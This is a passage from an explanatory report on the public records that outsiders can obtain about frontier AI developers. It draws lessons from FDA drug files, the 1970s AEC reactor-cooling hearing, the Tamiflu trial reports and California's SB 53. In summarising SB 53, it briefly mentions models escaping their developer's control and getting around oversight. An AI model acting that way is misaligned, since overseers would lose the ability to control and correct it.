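# Public records on frontier AI: what agencies hold, what outsiders can obtain, and what leaks supply

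## What a regulator's file is and why outside critics need one

A regulator's file is the set of documents a government agency holds on a product or company it supervises. It grows whenever a company must get permission to sell something, report on it afterwards, or admit inspectors. In many countries anyone can ask to read parts of such a file, and critics of nuclear power and drug makers built much of their case from papers they obtained this way.

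People who want to check a frontier AI developer's safety record have less to work with. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the companies that build them. Laws define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and sometimes also by the developer's revenue. Outsiders can use the finished model and test it for faults, but they can't see the full results of the developer's pre-release tests, the warnings its staff raised, or the versions it decided not to release. Most public knowledge of these comes from what the developer chose to publish, unless an agency, a court or a former employee has a copy.

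### What accumulates in a file

Drug approval in the United States shows how much information a regulator's file can contain. A company that wants to market a new drug must submit a new drug application (NDA) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Content and format of an NDA*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a signed form, an index, a summary and technical sections on chemistry, animal studies and clinical trials. The company must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, along with any other relevant information it received from any source. If it abandoned a controlled trial, it must still submit the protocol and a short account of the results. It must also supply data on each patient in the main trials, and an individual case form for each patient who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not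 anyone believes the drug was the cause. The FDA keeps one complete archival copy.

The agency then adds its own documents to the file. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer of psychiatric drugs, describes the process in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (2004). A physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and others each write a lengthy review, and they often rerun the company's analyses on the raw data. Their superiors add shorter reviews before the agency makes its decision. An FDA staff manual describes the resulting "action package" as a collection of the communications, reviews and other documents that give the rationale for the decision.

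The drug statute, published on GovInfo, requires the FDA's action package for an approved drug to include a summary review and the responsible directors' decision document. The review must note disagreements with the company and within the review team, explain how the agency resolved them, and give the reasons of anyone who did not concur. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. The FDA must post the package on its website within 30 days of approval if the drug's active ingredient is new, and otherwise within 30 days of the third request for it. It must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

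A regulator can keep a separate file on an employee's dissent. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, an employee who disagrees with an established position can submit a "differing professional opinion". NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005* explains that a panel, including one member chosen by the employee, then reviews the issue, and senior managers consider it. The contents list in NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO-2005-003)* (2006) includes a 15-page submission from February 16, 2005, a memo that set the panel its task nine days later, the panel's 14-page report of July 19, and comments on that report from the employee and the regional office about a week later. The NRC noted in a letter about a records request that the employee may ask for the whole file to be made public.

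### Why the contents carry weight as evidence

The company doesn't choose what goes into such a file, which is the file's most important property. Turner favors the FDA's files over medical journals for this reason. A company that wants to use a trial in an application has to register it with the FDA before running it, so the list of trials is fixed before anyone knows which results will favor the drug. Reviewers then apply the statistical method that the protocol specified in advance. Turner gives the example of a controlled-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine. A review article said three well-designed studies had shown the drug's efficacy against panic disorder. The FDA's statistical reviewer found one of the three strongly positive, one significant only on a secondary analysis, and one clearly negative.

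Making a false statement in a regulator's file is also riskier than making one in a press release. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires a nuclear licensee's submissions to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". More generally, section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or to conceal a material fact, in any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The ordinary maximum is five years in prison. The section does not cover honest mistakes and would not cover most exaggerations in a company blog post, though other laws may cover those exaggerations. Penalties for false filings with a US state or a European body depend on the law there.

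The file's dates also matter. To show that a company released a product despite a known fault, a critic has to establish that the company knew about the fault before the release, and a dated submission with a dated reply can do that where a later recollection can't. The NRC's rule requires a licensee that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety to notify the agency within two working days. But a licensee breaks that part of the rule only if it had itself identified the information as significant, so a company that never draws that conclusion has nothing to report under it.

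A common format lets outsiders compare one company with another. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* examined the action package of each new therapeutic drug approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. Researchers could ask the same questions of each package because all the packages had to meet similar requirements. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* compared the FDA's reviews of 24 trials of eight antipsychotics with the published literature. Frontier developers' safety reports are harder to compare because two companies may run different tests, or run the same test under different conditions.

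A regulator's file can still be incomplete or biased. Most of its data comes from the company, and the agency may never get data it doesn't think to ask for. Public access can also be uneven. Turner found in 2004 that the FDA had posted its reviews for some approved drugs but not others, for no reason he could see, and he expected the data behind unapproved applications to stay closed. In *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures*, Barbehenn of the consumer group Public Citizen told the agency that it had missed the legal time limit on several requests for approval packages. Barbehenn said the public had a strong interest in these packages because they contained more thorough analyses of risks and benefits by the agency's own scientists. Outsiders are less able to reproduce these staff analyses than any other part of the file.

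### The four states of a document

What an outsider can do about a missing document depends on where it is, if it is anywhere. There are four possibilities:

- Never written. Illinois has passed a law that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, but according to Tam, in *United States*, a survey of the new American rules, the audits begin only in 2028. Until then nobody holds an audit report under that law, and no right of access can produce one.
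- Held only by the developer. The full transcripts of a developer's internal safety tests are usually in this state. The developer may summarize them in a system card, which is its own published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and keep the transcripts themselves.
- Filed but closed. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The same California law exempts those reports from the state's public-records act.
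- Public. California also makes large developers publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anyone can read it on the company's website.

The first three can look identical to somebody who asks for a document and gets nothing, but the remedies differ. The requester can challenge an agency's refusal to release a closed file. If nobody has carried out an audit, an appeal won't produce one, and somebody has to change the law or persuade the company. Where only the developer has the document, the usual routes are a court order, a legislative subpoena, an employee who decides to talk, or the developer's consent.

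These states describe what the public can obtain, not who has seen a document. In October 2026, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, discussed warnings of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's draft share prospectus. Reuters had reviewed the draft and reported on it, but the draft was not yet public, so readers had to rely on what Reuters chose to report.

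### How a public-records request works

The main American law on access to government records is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the Department of Commerce that houses the government's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The basic FOIA process is simple, and NIST's *Freedom of Information Act* describes it.

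The requester writes a letter or an email that describes the records in as much detail as possible. The requester doesn't have to be a journalist or give a reason, although the purpose can affect the fees. The agency's FOIA office logs the request and sends it to the staff who might have the records, and they search their files. If they find something, they and the FOIA office review it against nine exemptions, the legal grounds for withholding a record. The exemptions cover classified documents, confidential business information and internal government communications, among other things.

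If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must redact (black out) that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate from it. Its reply must tell the requester whether it withheld anything and under which exemption. The law gives the agency 20 working days to answer, though Public Citizen's experience suggests that replies can take much longer.

A requester who thinks the agency withheld too much can appeal, first to a higher official and then to a federal court. A judge can order an agency to produce records that it improperly withheld, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. A company that submitted documents to an agency can also sue to stop the agency from releasing them.

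A request must be for a record that already exists. Agencies need not create documents or answer general questions, as Digital Media Law Project's *What Records Are Available Under FOIA* explains. So a request for "the evaluation report on this model that your office sent to its developer in May" is much better than "Did the government find this model safe?", provided the report exists.

For anyone interested in AI companies, the more serious restriction is that FOIA applies to federal agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its guidance that the act doesn't oblige a private business to release anything directly to the public, even a record it has already given to the government. The requester has to ask the agency for its copy. A citizen's guide from the House Oversight Democrats mentions one private company that the act does cover, the passenger railroad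 Amtrak. Congress, the federal courts, many White House offices and state governments are also outside the act, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources*, though states have their own records laws. If no agency holds a document, a requester has nobody to ask for it.

### What this means for frontier AI

Regulators have thick files on drug companies and reactor operators because those companies need their permission. No American, British or EU statute requires a developer to get a license before it releases a frontier model. The Common Dreams article claims that the United States also has no mandatory testing before deployment, but it goes too far in claiming that the country has no legal authority to halt a dangerous system. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that, according to Anthropic, US export controls forced it to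 halt access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Export controls can therefore stop a model, but they don't make a developer assemble its test data and submit them for review before every release, which is how a regulator builds its file on a drug company.

Congress may yet create something closer to a license. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". But Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It was still unclear what form any effort would take on December 1, after the midterm elections,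 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Reporting duties and government testing have nevertheless begun to produce files on frontier models since 2025. CAISI tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice give a safety and security report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Three American states have laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. New York's will require incident reports within 72 hours.

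One of the main purposes of California's SB 53 is to produce evidence. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because the companies have much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. This could produce many records, but officials do the checking, and they can use documents that the public has no right to see.

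## How critics of nuclear power and of drug makers used agency files

In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American nuclear reactors, opened a public hearing on whether the reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. A coalition of citizens' groups used the hearing, docket RM-50-1, to make public doubts that the agency's own experts had been raising in private. Decades later, medical researchers compared the FDA's reviews of drug trials with medical journals' accounts of the same trials, and found that the journals made the drugs look better. Both groups relied on evidence that an agency already held, but they obtained it by different routes, and FOIA played a smaller part in the nuclear case than one might expect.

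### The dispute over emergency cooling

In a typical American reactor, water carries heat away from tens of thousands of thin metal rods filled with uranium fuel. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would still produce enough heat to melt the core. An emergency core cooling system is meant to flood the core again within a minute or so. Engineers designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer programs, called codes, that calculated how hot the rods' metal cladding would get.

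*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon after the hearing, describes how the AEC's test station in Idaho checked the codes against a small model in late 1970. Steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had drained the model. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the codes had predicted a different result, and the case that real systems would work rested on similar codes.

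The AEC issued interim criteria on June 29, 1971, one of which limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2300°F. Every reactor that was operating or awaiting a license could meet the criteria, which was convenient for the AEC because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, explains that Congress had given the agency both jobs.

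### Collecting documents before the hearing

In the spring of 1971, Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate studying electricity costs at Harvard, saw a notice in the Federal Register giving the public 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded at MIT in 1969, and they filed a petition hours before the deadline. They heard about the Idaho tests from a Chicago organization supporting similar challenges around Lake Michigan. UCS published a report on the tests that July, and two national television networks covered it the same evening.

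UCS had no right to demand the AEC's papers at this stage, but it got many of them by asking. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an MIT physicist visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 1971 picked up some documents at Ford's request. Ford collected more at AEC headquarters in July, while there as a consultant on environmental economics. The civilian reactor program had been unclassified for years, so these reports weren't secret, but few people outside the field had copies.

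The group then compared the reports with the interim criteria. The AEC's calculations assumed that the fuel rods would keep their shape in an accident. In Oak Ridge's experiments, the rods had swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the AEC's limit, and swollen rods can block the channels that carry cooling water. The AEC had canceled funding for the experiments in June 1971, soon after the awkward results began to appear. UCS published its critique in October.

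In November Ford went to Oak Ridge with two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's published data that about 85 percent of the rods could block between 70 and 100 percent of a cooling channel, and wanted to know whether he was using the data properly. The laboratory's associate director later told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using it properly, within the limits of its accuracy. The visitors left with more documents and had also gained the trust of some of the people who wrote them, which probably mattered more in the long run.

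### The bargain over procedure

On November 30, 1971, the AEC announced a single national hearing on the interim criteria. It planned a "legislative-type" hearing, in which participants would make statements without the procedures of a trial, but the citizens' groups wanted those procedures. In a letter to the AEC's director of regulation, Cherry (1971), a Chicago lawyer for several of the groups, offered to have his clients stop attacking the cooling criteria in individual plant licensing cases. In return, they wanted sworn witnesses, cross-examination, subpoenas, the relevant documents at least 30 days before the hearing, and a decision based on the transcript. They were considering a lawsuit to stop the proceeding if the AEC refused.

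Cherry could bargain because the licensing cases were already causing trouble. Each month of delay in starting a reactor cost its owner millions of dollars, and in December the board hearing the case of New York's Indian Point 2 reactor told the AEC that it had serious questions about the criteria. The groups got much of what they had asked for. According to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), participants could question each other's witnesses and had to produce on request the documents they relied on. The commission also promised to decide on the record. But there was no formal discovery, which lets parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents, and nobody received subpoena power.

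The main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of electric utilities, and the citizens' groups, which appeared jointly as the Consolidated National Intervenors. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, count sixty citizens' groups and describe UCS as their technical arm. Ford collected references and questioned witnesses alongside Cherry, and Kendall did the technical analysis. The board and the industry's lawyers objected that Ford had never studied physics in college. The board let him take part provisionally because the groups said he was the best they could produce.

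### How the internal papers came out

As the hearing opened, Cherry argued that internal AEC papers should go into the record and that members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside safety experts, should answer questions in person. The AEC did not let the committee testify and withheld its formal review of the criteria. But it overruled its hearing board and released most of the other papers Cherry had asked for, chiefly staff memos on emergency cooling.

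The two sides explained the release differently. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* attributes it to the threat of a FOIA lawsuit. The commission's staff called it discretionary and claimed that the agency had handed over privileged memos and "drafts of drafts" that FOIA would never have reached. Both accounts could be true, since an agency that expects to win a lawsuit may still prefer to avoid one. No court ordered the release. The staff put the total supplied to participants at well over 50,000 pages.

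Leaks supplied more documents throughout the hearing. Cherry said that the AEC leaked "like a sieve" and that he received many papers by mail in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally handed Ford one of the most embarrassing documents, a sheet of advice for witnesses that listed "Never disagree with established policy" as its tenth item.

Each route's share is hard to measure exactly, but the hearing process supplied the most material by volume. Cherry and Ford drew on the released memos for their first cross-examinations, and they learned what else to look for from leaks and friendly scientists. FOIA provided a credible threat at one important moment. The threat would probably have produced much less without the hearing, which gave the AEC a reason to settle the argument quickly.

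### What the agency's experts said under oath

In one of the memos, dated June 1, 1971, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed reactor systems' performance, and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force drafting the criteria that the codes could not support licensing decisions. The date proved that the AEC had received the warning before it adopted the criteria four weeks later. At the hearing Rosen presented an eighty-page critique, and Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then the AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post and Colmar had asked for a transfer.

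Cherry asked the members of the task force whether any of them could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. Lauben said that if one variable in the codes was 20 percent lower than assumed, a cooling system that passed the test might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses testified that an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, the head of the task force, disagreed with Lauben's conclusion, but when Cherry asked which of them understood the subject better, Hanauer said that Lauben did.

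The Oak Ridge scientists testified next. P. L. Rittenhouse, whose work on fuel rods the AEC had stopped funding, had submitted bland written testimony. Under questioning he said that many colleagues shared his concerns, and when Cherry asked him to back that up, he read 28 names into the record. One was William Cottrell, who ran the laboratory's nuclear safety program. Cottrell had written to the AEC in December 1971 that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria would provide reasonable assurance that the cooling systems would work. One of his superiors had tried to get the letter back by calling it a draft, but Cottrell testified that it wasn't one.

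The questioning also revealed how the AEC handled unwelcome findings. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for the contractor that had carried out the Idaho tests, testified that AEC headquarters had made his company remove nearly all discussion of what the tests implied for real cooling systems. The next day, Milton Shaw, the AEC official in charge of reactor development and safety research, accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as a way to keep speculation out of reports. When Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his written testimony, Shaw could not name one. Haire later lost his post and moved to "program development", though his employer denied that this was a reprisal.

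The industry press thought the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had done badly, and these exchanges did hurt the agency. But the AEC's staff had a reasonable point when it described the disagreements as "shadings of technical opinion" on a hard subject. The staff also noted that, without a subpoena, it had presented twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and the Idaho contractor and made the views of its own two main dissenters available. The AEC's chairman had asked Oak Ridge's director to make sure his scientists testified without reservation. The intervenors exposed the split with good questions, but they could question these people only because the agency let them appear.

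The intervenors submitted 86 questions, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) responded in writing to the 17 that survived the board's review. The committee listed about a dozen parts of the approved calculations that experiments had not yet proven to be conservative, meaning that any error would be on the safe side. These included the treatment of blocked channels and the amount of heat stored in the fuel. The committee also agreed that one factor, 0.8 for the flow of coolant through the hottest part of the core, was arbitrary. Even so, it concluded that reactors could run "without undue risk" if their designers handled these matters properly. Both the critics and the AEC could therefore accurately cite the sworn document in support of their positions.

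The intervenors were also questioned. Kendall and Ford submitted 300 pages of testimony, and in August 1972 industry lawyers cross-examined Kendall on it for nearly two weeks. When a lawyer for Westinghouse, the largest manufacturer, asked whether anyone knew more about emergency cooling than Kendall and Ford, Ford readily said that the engineers at the AEC's laboratories did. Kendall added that nobody heard those engineers, and that he and Ford could speak more freely. By then the work had cost about $200,000, a substantial part of which the two men had raised themselves.

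### What the rule changed

The commissioners decided the matter on December 28, 1973. The Federal Register published the new rule a week later, after 125 days of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The main changes were these:

- The limit on the calculated temperature of the cladding fell from 2300°F to 2200°F.
- A new limit applied to oxidation, the reaction with steam that makes cladding brittle. It could consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
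- Calculations had to account for rods that swell or burst, and to apply both limits at the damaged spot.
- Calculations of the heat stored in the fuel had to allow for changes in the gap between the fuel pellets and the cladding.
- Owners of licensed reactors had about six months to submit new calculations, with any operating restrictions needed to comply.

The third change answered the objection UCS had raised in October 1971, when it compared the AEC's assumptions with the Oak Ridge experiments. Several of the other changes match items the advisory committee had said were missing. But the intervenors weren't solely responsible for the changes. The AEC's staff said the interim criteria had been written with the expectation that a combined limit on temperature and oxidation would replace the single temperature limit, and new research would have reached the AEC without a hearing. Kendall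 called the staff's proposals, which the commissioners largely adopted, mostly "cosmetic". He thought nobody had the experimental knowledge to say the systems would work.

The hearing also failed to stop the licensing of new plants. In the autumn of 1972, during the hearing, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with 17 new reactors. The intervenors felt betrayed because they had agreed to move their objections out of those cases. Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) reports that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued over 20 plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria. They lost. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975), the appeals court ruled that the AEC had not acted arbitrarily when it refused to shut the plants down or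 reduce their power.

The transcript had more effect outside the courtroom. It helped persuade Nader, who had waited to study the subject before he joined the campaign. A reporter at *Science* wrote a long series on the AEC's neglect of safety research, the *New York Times* began regular coverage, and ABC broadcast an hour-long documentary in May 1973. That same month the AEC's new chairman took reactor safety research away from Shaw, who soon resigned. The hearing was one of several pressures that led Congress to replace the AEC in 1975 with the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. The rule has long outlasted the AEC, and the NRC was still dealing with a petition to amend it half a century later.

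### Ford's later work with FOIA

FOIA became Ford's main tool only after the hearing. Congress strengthened the act in 1974 by adding deadlines for agencies and giving judges clearer power to inspect withheld records. Ford's 1982 book, *The cult of the atom*, drew on hundreds of requests that he and his UCS colleagues had made for the AEC's files. The files let him follow the argument inside the AEC over many years, while the hearing had shown him mainly the dispute over one set of criteria. He concluded that AEC experts had repeatedly warned of flaws that could lead to catastrophic accidents, and that senior officials had suppressed the reports and pressured their authors.

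Ford was a campaigner and read the files with hostility, but other people could request the same papers and check his reading. The bigger weakness was the delay. By the time the book appeared, utilities had built the reactors, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had already damaged public trust in them. Ford (2022) was still making this complaint forty years later in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, a review of a new official history of the NRC. He remarked that agencies allow such books because they come out long after the information could do the agency much harm.

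### Comparing drug reviews with medical journals

Researchers who study drugs can obtain many of the FDA's reviews of approved drugs, so they usually don't need a leak or a hearing. The best-known use of these reviews is *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, which former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and four colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008.

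The researchers began with the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They found the reviews of the four newer drugs on the FDA's website and used paper copies of the other eight that colleagues had obtained through FOIA. The reviews listed all 74 trials, with 12,564 patients in total, and gave the FDA's judgment of whether each trial had succeeded on the measure chosen in advance. The researchers then searched the medical literature for a publication of each trial, asked the companies about any they couldn't find, and compared the published results with the FDA's.

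| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94 percent of which appeared positive. The FDA had judged 51 percent of all 74 trials positive. Turner's group also calculated how much each drug improved symptoms compared with a placebo, using a standard scale that allows different trials to be combined. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs.

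All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo, so the study doesn't show that antidepressants are useless, although people have sometimes cited it that way. It also couldn't establish whether companies hadn't submitted the failed trials for publication or journals had rejected them. The FDA's files did show how many trials there had been, which no search of the journals could have revealed. Turner and others repeated the exercise in 2022 for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported about half of the negative trials, compared with about a tenth in the older group.

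### When test results count as trade secrets

Drug and device makers often object that safety data are trade secrets, which FOIA allows an agency to withhold. The leading ruling on this objection is *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). The consumer group had asked for data from clinical studies of artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing a cataract. The government favored a broad definition from general commercial law, under which almost any information that gives a business an advantage over its competitors could be a trade secret.

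The federal appeals court in Washington chose a narrower definition of a trade secret. It held that a trade secret under FOIA is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must be directly connected to the production process. This definition would cover a recipe for making a lens but not a record of how patients fared with the lens.

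This didn't give Public Citizen the documents, because the same exemption also protects confidential commercial information. The court agreed that the data were commercial, since the companies needed them to win approval, and sent the case back for a decision on whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Later rulings have strengthened the protection for commercial information, including *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), which favored companies that hand over information voluntarily.

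### Tamiflu and the European Medicines Agency

An FDA review summarizes a trial, but the company's own clinical study report may run to thousands of pages and include the protocol, detailed results and individual adverse events. The campaign to obtain these reports for the influenza drug Tamiflu began in 2009, when Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese pediatrician, commented on a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Governments were stockpiling the drug because it was supposed to prevent complications such as pneumonia. Hayashi pointed out that the review relied for this claim on one article that pooled ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full.

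The Cochrane reviewers asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the data. Roche first offered it under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers refused to sign. The *British Medical Journal* took up the case and published the correspondence. The reviewers also asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. In 2011 the EMA gave them thousands of pages, but its file was incomplete because it had never asked Roche for some of the reports. In 2013, after about four years, Roche agreed to release the full set.

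Cochrane's new review, published in April 2014, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions, and the drug caused nausea and vomiting in some patients. Britain had by then spent £424 million on its stockpile. In 2015, a group whose funding came originally from Roche analyzed individual patients' data and found fewer hospital admissions among people who actually had influenza. The reports let two groups with different loyalties argue from the same trials, but did not settle what Tamiflu does.

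A separate dispute had already begun to change the EMA's position on disclosure. In 2007 two Danish researchers requested the trial reports on two diet drugs, and the agency refused in order to protect the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who found that no commercial interest justified the refusal, and the agency agreed to release the reports in 2010. By then one of the drugs, rimonabant, had already left the European market because of its psychiatric side effects.

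The EMA went further in October 2014, when it adopted Policy 0070. For new applications, it would publish the clinical reports after deciding on the drug, without waiting for a request. The first reports appeared two years later. Companies may propose redacting commercially confidential passages, which the EMA can accept or reject, and they must obscure details that could identify patients. The EMA once planned to extend the policy to data on individual patients but has not done so. Drug makers challenged the agency's release of clinical reports under the EU's access law, and in January 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that the reports had no general presumption of confidentiality.

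The EMA suspended publication of most reports in December 2018 because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam and it lacked the staff to continue. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines, but for almost five years researchers who wanted other reports had to request them one at a time. The agency resumed publication in September 2023, at first only for drugs with new active ingredients.

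### A checklist for AI records

Five features made these files useful, and the same features can be used to judge any record on a frontier model. A record doesn't need all five. Turner's group managed without a public hearing, and the reactor critics had no subpoenas but got by with leaks and a good deal of luck. The first and last features are the hardest to do without, because a critic who lacks both depends on what the company or a leaker chooses to supply.

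1. A duty to file. Does the law require the company to submit the record, including results that count against its product? The EMA could not release Tamiflu reports that it had never requested.
2. Raw data. Is there enough detail for an outsider to redo the analysis? Kendall worked from Oak Ridge's measurements of burst fuel rods. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the test questions, the model's full answers and the rules for scoring them.
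3. Staff dissent. Did the agency's own experts write down what they thought, with names and dates, and does the record keep the views of those who lost the argument? An unsigned summary of an agency's conclusions would have hidden Rosen's and Colmar's memo.
4. A contestable decision. Is there a license, approval or rule that outsiders can challenge, and must the agency answer them on the record? Without pending licenses to contest, Cherry would have had little to bargain with.
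5. A right of access. Can a member of the public demand the record, get a reasoned reply and appeal a refusal, and how long does that take in practice? The request for the rimonabant reports succeeded after three years, when the drug was already off the market.

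## What developers publish about their frontier models

An investigator should begin with what developers have already published on their websites, which anyone can read without permission. In California, some of this material now has legal force. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It made compulsory the safety frameworks and reports on new models that the leading companies had already been publishing by choice.

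California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the act's fines.

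Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold, since a developer can keep the amount of computing used private. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider in its annual review of the definitions whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

### The framework and the transparency report

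A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that deals with catastrophic risk. The act defines this narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harm that a chatbot does to people one at a time falls outside this definition, so a framework can omit it and still comply.

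The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- reducing the risks that the tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
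- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that the company carries out these processes
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

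The act lets each company decide the substance of its approach. It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, for example, and no minimum amount of outside testing. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than the model's release. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they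 took to follow their framework.

Because the law requires summaries, a developer can comply without publishing any test questions or answers. It also doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally or gives to outsiders mainly for testing. Large developers confidentially send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

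A developer may redact these published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules help investigators because a described redaction proves that a fuller text exists, and a court or the attorney general might later obtain it. But the developer makes the redactions, and the act gives readers no procedure for challenging them. The five-year rule applies only to information that the developer removed from a document. It doesn't require the developer to keep the test logs behind a summary, although other laws or a pending lawsuit might.

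SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement doesn't break these rules if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That isn't much for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a member of the public who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

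The office may also have trouble spotting violations itself. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Since SB 53 requires no regular inspection or audit, this seems a fair description of how the state would learn of a problem the company hadn't disclosed.

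### Where system cards go further than the law

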